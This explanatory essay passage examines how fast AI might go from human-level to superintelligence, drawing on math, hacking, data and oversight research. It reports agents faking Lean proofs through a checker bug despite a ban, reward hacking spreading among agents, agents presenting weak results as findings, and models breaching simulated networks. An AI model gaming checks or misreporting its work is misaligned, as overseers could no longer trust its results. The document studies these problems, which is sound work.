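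Grace also considers whether human-like thinking might benefit more from extra hardware than chess programs do. Those programs gain 30 to 60 Elo points each time their hardware doubles. For people, Grace makes a very rough estimate from brain size. The standard deviation of brain size is about 10%, so a doubling is about seven standard deviations. Brain size has a correlation of about one-third with intelligence, so doubling it would go with roughly two more standard deviations of intelligence. If intelligence explains half of the variation in chess skill, and a standard deviation of skill is about 300 Elo points, the gain is 2 × ½ × 300 = 300 points.

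That would be five to ten times the gain for chess programs, and a system that scaled this well might cross the human range much faster. But the estimate extrapolates from small differences among people to a brain size no one has, and a correlation doesn't show that a larger brain would make anyone smarter.

AI Impacts points out that harmful mutations enter the population in every generation, so people would differ in ability whether or not brains were easy to improve. Similarly, breaking a random part of a car makes it slower, but measuring the slowdown is little help in judging how hard it would be to design a faster car. The width of the human range is therefore weak evidence, for either side, about how hard it is to go beyond it. The dates when machines actually crossed that range are better evidence, but the examples are few and mostly games.

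### Mathematics since 2025

AI has progressed much faster in mathematics than it did in chess. In 2023 ChatGPT still got sums wrong. In July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students. Olympiad problems are hard, but they have known answers, and a talented teenager can solve them in a few hours.

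The next stage was research problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 of them. It slightly improved on the best known result for 23 and matched it for 36. Gómez-Serrano noted that an expert in the right area might have found any one of the improvements. It was unusual for a single system to find them in so many areas.

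Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes OpenAI's later results in mathematics. In May 2026, one of its models resolved a fairly well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. In September, OpenAI solved a version of the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow and carries a million-dollar prize. In October, it released 706 significant results at once.

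The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns a function whose zeros help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that a research version of Claude tried and failed to solve it in the summer of 2026, but improved a long-standing result on how many of the zeros behave as the hypothesis predicts. In October, AI proved a weaker version, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts were able to unpack the proof. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, announced a proof of the full hypothesis. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed every step the next day with several proof-checking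 programs.

This proof came only sixteen months after the olympiad medals, and hardly anyone expected it so soon. Williams reports that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. A panel of forecasters with strong track records had given AI a 10% chance of solving even one more of the million-dollar problems by the end of the year. People judge how hard a problem is by how long others have failed to solve it, and that was a bad guide here.

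It is less clear that machines have passed human level in mathematics than in chess. Mathematicians have no Elo rating, and one spectacular proof doesn't make a system better than every mathematician at everything they do. Alpöge worked with Claude, so neither produced the result alone. OpenAI's system also failed on most of the problems it attempted for the October release. And Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI, which other mathematicians are still checking. If it is correct, the problem was within the reach of an unaided person.

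### Hacking since April 2026

Computer security went through a similar change in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks and instructs models to break into them. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the best models could barely complete beginner-level security tasks in early 2024. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a whole simulated network, called "The Last Ones".

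That attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. The network was small and weakly defended, and no one was watching for intruders. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview failed on "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system, but that a newer version solved it in 3 of 10 attempts.

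AISI then spent five months designing and securing Zero Energy, a harder network without the kind of weak path that its earlier networks had for models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, at 42.6 hours and $429. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the network to hold out for much longer.

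The conditions still favored the models. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, there were no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The runs also measured whether a model could get in, rather than whether it was better than the best human attackers. So they are good evidence of very fast progress, but weaker evidence that AI has surpassed the best humans at security.

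### From single fields to all of them

Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Chess was also once seen as a high point of human intellect, until Deep Blue mastered it while being unable to do almost anything else. Williams raises the possibility that AI might likewise solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

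Deep Blue and the Go and image-labeling programs were separate systems, and progress in one did little for the others. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, is a single general model that is very good at advanced mathematics and also breaks into hardened networks. The recent cases are better evidence about general AI than the old ones because they show one system moving quickly through the human range in two quite different fields.

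The same model did much worse in Epoch's trial on real office work. It is easier to train a system in fields such as chess, mathematics and hacking, where results can be checked quickly and reliably. Software can check a proof, for example, and it is clear whether an attacker controls a network. There is no such check for whether a research article is good, and a corporate strategy is even harder to judge.

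Progress in the checkable fields could still help with the others if it speeds up AI research, which draws heavily on mathematics and programming. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* weighs that feedback against the growing difficulty of finding improvements once researchers have made the easy ones. Without such help, the date of ASI depends on the fields that improve most slowly. Management and diplomacy have no equivalent of an Elo rating, and the results of a decision may take years to appear. ASI could follow AGI within a few years if AI moves through the human range in these fields as fast as it did in image labeling, but the wait could be decades if it moves as slowly as it did in chess.

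## Learning beyond what people can teach

Outside mathematics, programming and a few other fields where answers are easy to check, AI systems still learn mainly from people. They study what people have written, imitate experts whom companies pay to demonstrate a task, and adjust to people's ratings of their answers. This leads to a well-known argument that the step from AGI to ASI will be hard:

1. Current systems learn largely from human work.
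2. No human work shows superhuman skill across virtually all fields.
3. A method that reaches human level by learning from people may therefore fail to go much beyond it.

The argument is that superintelligence is harder to build because people can't supply examples of superhuman work. A company that wants its AI to draft contracts as well as a good lawyer can collect thousands of contracts by good lawyers. It can't collect any by a lawyer far better than anyone alive, because no such lawyer exists.

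The first premise is less true than it used to be. According to *From AGI to ASI*, the later stages of training, which often use artificial practice tasks and carefully selected data, have begun to use as much computing power as text prediction, or more.

The conclusion also doesn't follow from the two premises alone, because a system can learn from people and still outperform each of them. Suppose nine radiologists are each right about 80% of scans, and their mistakes are independent. Their majority verdict is right about 98% of the time, so a system that learned to predict that verdict would be more accurate than any of them. The gain is smaller in practice because real radiologists tend to miss the same difficult tumors. A system could also combine the knowledge of many specialists, like the all-round expert in the earlier example. Such pooling might take a system to the top of the human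 range or somewhat past it, but most definitions of ASI require much more.

### The human-quality ceiling

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines how a shortage of data would affect recursive self-improvement. A company training an AI to build financial models might have too few spreadsheets (a shortage of quantity), only spreadsheets by mediocre analysts (quality), or only finished spreadsheets with no record of how the analysts built them (coverage).

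The quantity of training data gets the most public attention, because models have been growing faster than the supply of new text, and some researchers expect developers to run out within the decade. Forethought worries about quantity least because, in its scenario, AI researchers make progress mainly by finding better algorithms, which get the same abilities from less data, and they can reuse the same data in every experiment.

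The quality of training material becomes a problem at what Forethought calls the human-quality ceiling, the best material that developers can get from human experts and their work. Up to that ceiling, developers only have to capture skill that already exists. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations, and startups such as Mechanize turn existing software into difficult exercises for AI. Above the ceiling, someone has to make better examples than any that exist.

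An AI can learn beyond what people can teach it. It can spend a day on a problem and then learn to produce the answer in a minute, and people can often set problems they couldn't solve themselves and check the answers. But learning this way takes more work and computing power than copying an expert. Forethought therefore expects progress to slow once the training data is better than human experts can provide. The slowdown may be small, because in many areas the data is already close to that level and progress may not have slowed.

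### The paradigm tax

Forethought worries that training data will not adequately cover techniques that AI invents. Today's models understand the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, because they were trained on millions of blog posts, tutorials and programs about it. The original paper alone would not have been enough. If an AI invents a better design, the only writing about it will be a few papers by that AI.

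A human researcher could learn the new design from those papers, but current AI has low sample efficiency, meaning that it needs far more examples than a person to learn something new. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the news site Transformer, points out that a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, a tiny fraction of what Waymo's cars needed. Forethought expects this weakness to persist when AI first matches human researchers overall, because AI will make up for it by being faster, more numerous and better read. The AI could then be as good as people at the old techniques but worse at the ones it has just invented. Forethought calls the effort needed to catch up the "paradigm tax".

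AI needs more examples than people do to learn a new design. Developers can have AI write a large and varied collection of examples of the design in use, though AI often learns less from AI-written material than from human-written material. They can also work on getting AI to learn from fewer examples, and the extra ones will no longer be needed once it can learn from as few as people do.

Forethought concludes that the ceiling and the tax would slow recursive self-improvement but not stop it from accelerating. It considers them unlikely to more than double the time the process takes.

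### Whether every step gets harder by the same amount

That conclusion assumes that "the handicap is the same at every stage", as Forethought's summary puts it. Even if the data problem made every step take 50% longer, each could still be shorter than the one before. Suppose that, without any data problem, the first step beyond AGI would take 12 months and each later step would take two-thirds as long as the previous one. With the 50% delay, the first three steps would take 18, 12 and 8 months.

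| Step | No handicap | Constant handicap of 50% | Handicap that grows by half each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| 2 | 8 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| 3 | 5.3 months | 8 months | 18 months |
| 4 | 3.6 months | 5.3 months | 18 months |

With a constant handicap, the four steps take 43 months instead of 29, but each step is still shorter than the one before. If the handicap grows by a factor of 1.5 at each step, the steps no longer get shorter.

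Forethought also describes the effect of the ceiling as a "one-time slowdown". This is consistent with a constant handicap, because the pace can drop once and stay lower, making every later step take longer. The account of the paradigm tax is less consistent. In the summary, the tax returns with each new paradigm, but in the main text, developers eventually eliminate it by improving sample efficiency. If they can, the later steps will be quicker than the middle column suggests.

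But the handicap could grow. Each round of examples has to be better than the last, so each may take more computing power to make, and checking the examples may get harder as the work moves further beyond what people understand. However, the AI that makes and checks them also improves each round. The analysis doesn't establish which effect is stronger, so Forethought's conclusion is a reasonable guess.

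### How AlphaZero surpassed human players

AlphaZero went far beyond human players by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. It learned chess by repeating a loop:

1. A neural network looks at a position, suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning.
2. A search program follows up those suggestions, working out what could happen several moves later. The move it settles on is usually better than the network's first idea.
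3. AlphaZero plays that move, then does the same for the other side, until the game ends.
4. Training adjusts the network so that it is more likely to suggest the moves the search chose, and better at predicting who will win.
5. The improved network plays the next games.

The network might give a rook sacrifice only a 2% chance of being the best move, while the search finds that it forces checkmate nine moves later. After training, the network rates similar sacrifices more highly. The search then finds them sooner and has more time to look further ahead, so it keeps producing better examples than the network could alone. Transformer reports that the program mastered chess in four hours of training.

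The loop depends on exact rules, because the search has to work out what the board will look like after every move. It also depends on a clear winner, and on games that take little enough computation to be played in huge numbers.

Formal mathematics, with proofs written in Lean, meets all of these conditions fairly well. Developers can have an AI write many problems and solutions, keep those that pass a check, and train the next model on them. Programming meets the conditions less well, because a program can pass its tests and still be badly written. Reed (2026) notes in *The Goodhart Singularity* that on SWE-Bench, a set of real programming tasks, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automated graders accept.

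Most other work lacks at least one of the conditions. A diplomat has no rulebook for predicting how a foreign minister will react to each possible offer. A school has no final score, and parents, teachers and pupils may disagree about which of two years went better. Surgeons can't operate on a million patients to find out what works. Self-driving cars have traffic laws to follow and an obvious way to fail, yet they have taken decades to develop because no company could let them crash as often as AlphaZero lost chess games in training.

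Good simulators extend the method to more tasks. *From AGI to ASI* describes, for example, how DeepMind's Adaptive Agent learned general skills from a very large set of computer-generated tasks involving several agents. But practising diplomacy with a simulated foreign minister is useful only if the simulation behaves like a real minister.

### Training on AI output

Language models can also learn from text that AI has written, though a few years ago this looked like a dead end. In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues found evidence that models stop improving, and can even get worse, when developers simply train them repeatedly on their own output. Mistakes in one model's output become part of the next model's training data.

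Developers have since found ways to avoid this. They run a model for longer on each problem or search through many possible answers, then train the next model on the improved results, much as AlphaZero's network was trained on the results of its search. Researchers have also had success filtering or augmenting AI output before training on it. According to Forethought, models trained only on synthetic data often do worse than models trained on a mixture of synthetic and human data. By 2026, the major companies were routinely using the output of their largest models to train smaller ones.

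Training on AI output can work well if something improves the output first. In mathematics, a proof checker can remove the bad answers. To evaluate a legal strategy, a model has to rely on its own judgment or a person's, and thinking for longer won't necessarily correct a false belief it started with.

### The abstraction barrier

Even a perfect checker is little help to a system that never produces the right idea. Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind suggests that AI trained mainly on human writing may be limited to human concepts, a hypothesis that *From AGI to ASI* calls the "abstraction barrier". The paper gives the example of a modern model trained on as much text as usual, but with no scientific knowledge later than Isaac Newton's predecessors. The model would have no concept of calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. Genewein and colleagues think it very unlikely that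 such a model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics. Today's models can use the concepts of force and causality because people worked them out slowly, by observing the world and testing their ideas, and then wrote them down.

If the barrier is real, an individual AI might level off near human ability, with superhuman speed and memory but no fundamentally new ideas. To get further, it would have to form concepts from raw observations and test them in physical experiments, whose speed would partly limit its progress. Genewein and colleagues still think that a large group of such AIs might amount to an ASI.

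The thought experiment is a very hard test, because no one alive in 1650 could have reasoned their way to general relativity either. People took more than 250 years to develop it, with new instruments and many intermediate theories, so a fair comparison would give the model the same opportunities.

The hypothesis also rests on a disputed view of consciousness. Lerchner's *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026) argues that computation is a description, not an intrinsic physical process, and that it depends on a conscious "mapmaker" to divide continuous physics into meaningful symbols. On this view, a computer can simulate consciousness but not have it. Even if this is true, a machine with no experience might produce useful new concepts, just as the man in Searle's Chinese room produces good answers without understanding them. Researchers can look for such concepts without first settling what consciousness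 is.

### Models trained on old texts

In February 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed training a model on what people knew up to 1911 and testing whether it discovered general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Researchers have to train a new model on old texts because a modern model's later knowledge can still affect its answers even if they tell it to forget that knowledge, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) explains.

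Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on texts from before 1900. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily that draws on a report in Nature, describes the results. Hla gave the model facts such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal, as well as the elevator thought experiment that helped Einstein develop general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of a photon. But it usually failed, and it mostly imitated the language of old physics without working out how the phenomena were connected.

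One of the largest models of this kind is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained it on 260 billion tokens, or pieces of words, of English text from before 1931. That cutoff is too late for Hassabis's test, but early enough to check whether a model that has never read about digital computers can learn to program one. They gave talkie and smaller models a few example Python programs, then 100 attempts at each new problem. The models solved only problems that needed one simple line or a small change to an example. In one case, talkie saw a program that encoded a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Larger models did better, but the improvement was slow.

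These failures are weak evidence for an abstraction barrier, because the models are small and their training material is poor. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with a 1913 cutoff, for which only 54 billion tokens were collected. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same computing power, models trained on machine-read scans of old texts achieved only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. They estimate that they could collect over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Even that model's performance would be little evidence of what the systems now proving famous conjectures could do with the knowledge of 1911.

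A success would also be hard to interpret, because misdated documents and modern footnotes bring later facts into the training data. Talkie, for example, contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War.

Other researchers have used invented worlds, which don't depend on old texts. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and his colleagues gave an AI model data from many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. Zhang reports that instead of learning one law of gravity, the model came up with a different, wrong law for each system. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) evaluated leading models on a physics that scientists abandoned long ago. The models passed 6 of 15 trials. GPT passed four of its five, Claude two and Gemini none, and the failures came from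 slipping back into Newton's concepts. This shows difficulty in giving up a familiar concept, which is related to inventing a new one but isn't the same.

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) thinks the missing ability is abduction, the invention of a hypothesis that would explain an observation. Language models are good at generalizing from many examples and are getting good at deduction. But Einstein had very little data to generalize from, and he couldn't deduce his starting assumptions because his deductions began from them. Zahavy concludes that language models are structurally incapable of abduction of this kind, and that AI needs realistic models of the physical world to supply something like sensory experience. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) offers Max Planck as a counterexample. Planck's quantum hypothesis came from a contradiction within the mathematics of existing theory,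 and he needed no sensory experience to formulate it.

Mathematics provides some evidence that AI can form at least small new concepts. Mullainathan called the Erdős result of May 2026 a real conceptual advance because the AI introduced some new abstractions of its own. The AI still drew on existing ideas from the mathematical literature. The result is hard to reconcile with an absolute barrier to AI forming new concepts, but introducing a small abstraction in a proof is a far smaller advance than developing a new theory of gravity.

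### Practice in the real economy

Most jobs call for practice more often than for new concepts. Reed argues that even a company whose AI does all its AI research won't quickly get a superintelligence, because AI companies don't have the data their models would need to practice most kinds of work. Programming is an exception, since a programmer's work is text, and there is an enormous amount of it on the internet. For most jobs, the available text only describes the work or gives advice about it. Reed compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games.

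Reed thinks better sample efficiency wouldn't solve the problem, because an AI that learns a thousand times more from each example still needs examples. He doubts that simulation would solve it either. An AI in a data center couldn't be sure that its simulated customers behaved like real ones, and nobody knows what people will pay for a new product until it goes on sale. Playing Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours, has made Reed cautious about planning in isolation. He spends weeks preparing a strategy, and the game stops resembling his plan within about five minutes.

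Forethought replies that skeptics confuse a trained network with the method that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning method can master either game. Researchers developed the transformer for text, and it also works for images, sound and robots. Evolution shaped the human brain for life on the savanna, yet people can learn string theory. An AI researcher could develop a learning method on mathematics and programming, then test it on accounting software or an old government computer system. If it worked well there too, it would probably work for real jobs.

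The AI would still need some data about each job. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore head cameras, they would produce 300 years of experience within four months. It guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the rapid progress in the data center.

Reed doubts that AI researchers could recognize a good general learning method without a wide range of real problems to test it on. He also expects the recording to take longer. He told Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera, developers would need months of data, their first attempt would fail, and they would have to work out how to use this new kind of material. AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, but money may not fix all of these problems. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training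 environments for AI developers, says there are only so many top experts to hire and that going too fast produces "slop".

Many firms would also refuse to share their data, since it may be what keeps them ahead of competitors. Forethought responds that an AI company could pay a very high price for the data, or train a separate AI that only the firm supplying the data could use. It admits that employees might resist their own replacement and that some firms would still refuse.

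Forethought has the stronger case on transfer, because people learn jobs that evolution never prepared them for. Reed's point about missing data also matters less once someone starts recording, and the remaining disagreement is mostly about whether the process takes months or years. But an AI that learns only from recordings of a thousand bankers can get no further than the human-quality ceiling. To become much better than the best banker, it would have to try things that bankers haven't tried and see how they turn out. An online bank can compare two versions of its application form in an afternoon, but a loan to a new factory may take ten years to succeed or fail, and running more copies of the AI would not shorten the wait.

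## Judging and aligning systems more able than people

Practice improves a system only if something distinguishes its good attempts from its bad ones. In reinforcement learning, that is the reward. AlphaZero's reward came from the rules of chess, but a score for a legal opinion or a hospital budget has to come from a person, a program or another AI, any of which may be wrong.

### When the grader knows less than the system

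Random mistakes by the grader do little harm. Suppose a grader compares pairs of legal opinions and picks the better one only 60% of the time, with no pattern to the errors. Over 1,000 comparisons, about 600 will push the system toward better opinions and 400 toward worse ones, so it still improves and may end up better than the grader. But if both opinions are beyond the grader's understanding, the grader can only guess, so the pushes cancel out and the system stops improving.

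Graders' mistakes are worse when they follow a pattern. Suppose a system can write medical advice in two styles. The cautious style is right 90% of the time, but graders find it hard to follow and approve only 70% of it. The confident style is right 60% of the time, and graders approve 85% of it. Training will favor the confident style, so the system's score will rise while its advice becomes less accurate. Researchers call this reward hacking, getting a high score without doing the task properly. The system doesn't need to intend deception, because training reinforces whatever graders approve.

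### The evaluation problem

*From AGI to ASI* describes a broader difficulty, the evaluation problem. Developers don't have the kind of score they need to keep improving a general system past human level. It would have to cover general ability, give frequent feedback, still work when the system is better than any person, and scale up as fast as the system improves.

Systems already reach top scores on new benchmarks faster and faster. A strong system optimized to score well may also find bugs that the test's designers never anticipated. Once systems surpass people, developers can no longer rely on human answers as a standard. If experts wrote the answer key, a system will lose marks where it is right and the experts were wrong. People could judge each answer themselves, but they would be too slow, and eventually they might not understand the answers.

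Nobody knows how to design a finite test of general superhuman ability. Researchers can show that a system is superhuman at 100 separate tasks, but they don't yet know how to choose those tasks so that success on them implies success on the tasks they left out.

Genewein and colleagues suggest two ways to test such systems. The first is to generate tests automatically. One system can set problems for another, or systems can compete with each other, which is how chess programs continued to get meaningful ratings after they surpassed every human. A test called SuperARC generates puzzles at chosen levels of complexity, so it can go beyond human level. But a system could become very good at such puzzles without getting better at other tasks, such as running a school. The second way is to judge systems on an open-ended goal that requires general intelligence, such as scientific progress. However,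 major discoveries are rare, so the feedback would be slow and noisy.

### A proof and a business plan

Formal mathematics largely avoids this problem. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) explains that the program that checks proofs in Lean is kept small so that people can audit it, and that it can list every assumption a proof uses. Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proof or follow its reasoning. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) recounts how the organizations behind Lean and its shared library certified the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis without waiting for a journal's referees.

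People still have to check what has been proved. Lean checks that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. When models translated problems into Lean for a 2025 benchmark, an automated filter for meaning rejected most of the translations that Lean had accepted, and experts then removed more.

Suppose a retailer asks an AI for a ten-year business plan. A program can check the arithmetic, but the plan's success depends on customers, competitors and interest rates. The retailer would have to wait a decade for the result, which would be weak evidence of the plan's quality because a plan with a 70% chance of success still fails three times in ten. A researcher would need about 350 plans from each of two planners to reliably tell a 70% success rate from a 60% one. Experienced executives could give an opinion straight away,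 but their opinion becomes less useful once the AI's plans rely on reasoning they can't follow.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. Part of its evidence is an experiment from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), in which agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The researchers who had written the papers then graded the results.

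The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, and the graders rejected both. The agents started with ideas similar to the human researchers', but tested them on small or artificial datasets, gave up on the most ambitious ones within ten hours, and presented weak negative results as findings. Both stopped before they had used half their budget. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had nearly all the same problems.

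That is better evidence that a gap exists than that it is growing, because two papers from one summer can't show a trend. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and stronger models have come out since. Checking is only part of the difficulty. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents tried to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The agents could measure the gain from a new technique, yet their best efforts achieved only 15% of the gain from the human-made one.

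### A mathematics conference where agents cheated

An automatic check is only as reliable as the software around it. Paglieri and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind found this when they simulated a mathematics conference to study how AI agents collaborate, which they describe in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*.

Clark (2026) describes in *Import AI 472* a conference where 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 71 problems to prove in Lean. Some problems were simple and others were unsolved conjectures. The agents could post on a public board, send private messages, and read a library of all accepted proofs. Cheating was forbidden and would earn zero credit. Once an agent's proof was accepted, that problem was closed to the other agents.

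In the first hour, the agents properly solved 37 problems. Then one found a bug in the submission checker that let it turn a hard conjecture into a trivial statement and prove that instead. Other agents found the fake proofs in the library and copied the method. Within 27 minutes, they had "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

Nine agents used the fault with little hesitation, and five more did so after holding back. One of them had seen fakes accepted without penalty and concluded that the warning "now appears to be a bluff". Honest agents were also at a disadvantage, since a rival could close a problem with a fake proof while they were still looking for a real one.

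Another 24 agents refused to cheat. They examined the library, warned others, proposed repairs and filed complaints with the organizers, and one said it would prove nothing more until the organizers restored integrity. But nobody was reading the complaints during the run, and the agents had no way to remove a fake or penalize whoever had submitted it. The other 62 never noticed, and many kept working on problems that were already closed.

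The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the same behavior appeared in independent runs. Paglieri and colleagues doubt that developers can solve the problem by fixing one fault at a time, because agents exploit faults quickly and persistently. They want agents to have proper ways to dispute results and penalize cheats. Genewein and colleagues think AI monitors could help, provided they can resist persuasion and don't collude with the agents they watch.

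The whistleblowers are a hopeful sign, but the experiment didn't test the hardest case, in which the cheat is much more capable than its reviewers. Every agent ran on the same model, so the honest ones were as capable as the cheats, and the fakes were easy to recognize once someone looked. A much stronger system might produce a fake that no weaker reviewer could recognize.

Catching a cheat may not be enough either. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that varied what agents could see of their teammates' work. When agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, a third cheated in the first round, with no example to copy. After seeing a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated if it had been accepted, and 34% did even if an AI reviewer had rejected it. The habit also carried over to a new problem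 with no examples in view, where 70% of agents cheated if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen none.

### Ways to help the grader

Formal proof works outside mathematics wherever people can state the goal exactly. For instance, a proof can establish that a program never divides by zero, and an AI that rewrites its own software could use such proofs to avoid breaking it. But a proof can't establish that a school is well run, because nobody can write that as a formal statement.

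For work like that, an AI can help a human grader by pointing out possible errors. Kirgis and colleagues had their agents send drafts to AI reviewers. Over dozens of rounds, the agents' own reviewing never recommended acceptance, and the AI reviews raised many of the problems human experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, but a human grader with those reviews would have known where to look. AI judges can also be too lenient, as the automated judge on the Remote Labor Index was. An assistant with the same blind spots as the system it reviews will miss the same errors, and a person who can't check the assistant's claims has to decide whether to trust them.

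Another proposal is to split a task into parts that people can check. In 2018, Paul Christiano and colleagues developed a version called iterated amplification. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a 2,000-page merger agreement treats small shareholders fairly. She can't study all of it, but 100 copies of an AI could each report on 20 pages, and she could base her answer on the reports. Developers would then train the AI to produce her answer directly. The improved AI would help her answer a harder question, and the process would repeat.

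The method depends on how well the task divides. If a definition on page 12 changes the meaning of a payment clause on page 1,900, separate reports on those pages may both be accurate and still miss the problem. The chance of an error also grows with the number of reports. If each of 100 reports has a 99% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

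In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a less knowledgeable judge picks the winner. The method is meant to help judges recognize flaws they couldn't have found themselves, by having the opposing debater point them out. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested this with questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 60% to 88% and AI judges' accuracy from 48% to 76%.

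That is a large improvement, but the debaters could support their claims with quotations from the story, and the judges could trust these because software verified them. A debate about a ten-year business plan would have no such text to quote. The debaters also knew more than the judges mainly because they had read the story. An ASI might rely on concepts that its judge couldn't learn in the time available, and then the more persuasive side could win even if it was wrong.

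### Training strong models with weak ones

Burns and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI tried to study the problem before anyone had a superhuman system. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, they used a weak model to stand in for people and a strong one to stand in for an ASI. They first trained a model about as capable as GPT-2 on correct answers, then had it answer new questions, mistakes included. Next they trained GPT-4 on those flawed answers. Finally, they compared this GPT-4 with one trained on correct answers. Their measure was the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovered:

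gap recovered = (strong model with weak teacher − weak teacher) ÷ (strong model with correct answers − weak teacher)

If the weak teacher scores 60%, GPT-4 trained on correct answers scores 90%, and GPT-4 trained on the weak teacher's answers scores 75%, then GPT-4 has recovered 15 of the 30 points, or half the gap. On language tasks, it typically recovered about that share. GPT-4 often did not copy the teacher's mistakes because it had already learned a good deal about the tasks. When Burns and colleagues changed the training so that GPT-4 could keep its confident answers even when they differed from the teacher's, it recovered almost 80% of the gap.

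The strong model did much worse at predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, usually recovering only about 10% of the gap. This is worrying because grading open-ended work requires judging which answer is better. The comparison with an ASI is also imperfect. GPT-4 had learned from people who could already do these tasks, whereas an ASI would have no examples of superhuman work to learn from. A model trained on human writing may also imitate human mistakes more easily than a small model's mistakes.

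*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) estimates the chance that oversight would succeed through a chain of supervisors, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. The estimates are based on how models of different abilities performed against each other in four games. For a total gap of 400 Elo points in general ability, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% in debate but only 10.0% when the overseer had to catch a backdoor hidden in computer code. A 400-point gap is large, equivalent to an expected score of about 91% for the stronger player in chess, but the gap between people and an ASI could be far larger.

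By 2026, AI was doing some of this research itself. Kirgis and colleagues list an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2026) in which AI agents, working in parallel, looked for better ways to train a strong model with a weak one. The agents outperformed a limited human baseline. However, they could automatically score each method by the finished model's performance because the right answers were known. With a real ASI, nobody would have the answers needed to calculate that score.

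### An ASI that does what people intend

Building an ASI is one task, and building an ASI that does what people intend is another. The second kind of system is a subset of the first, so the argument from inclusion applies again, with W as the least work needed:

W(ASI) ≤ W(ASI that does what people intend)

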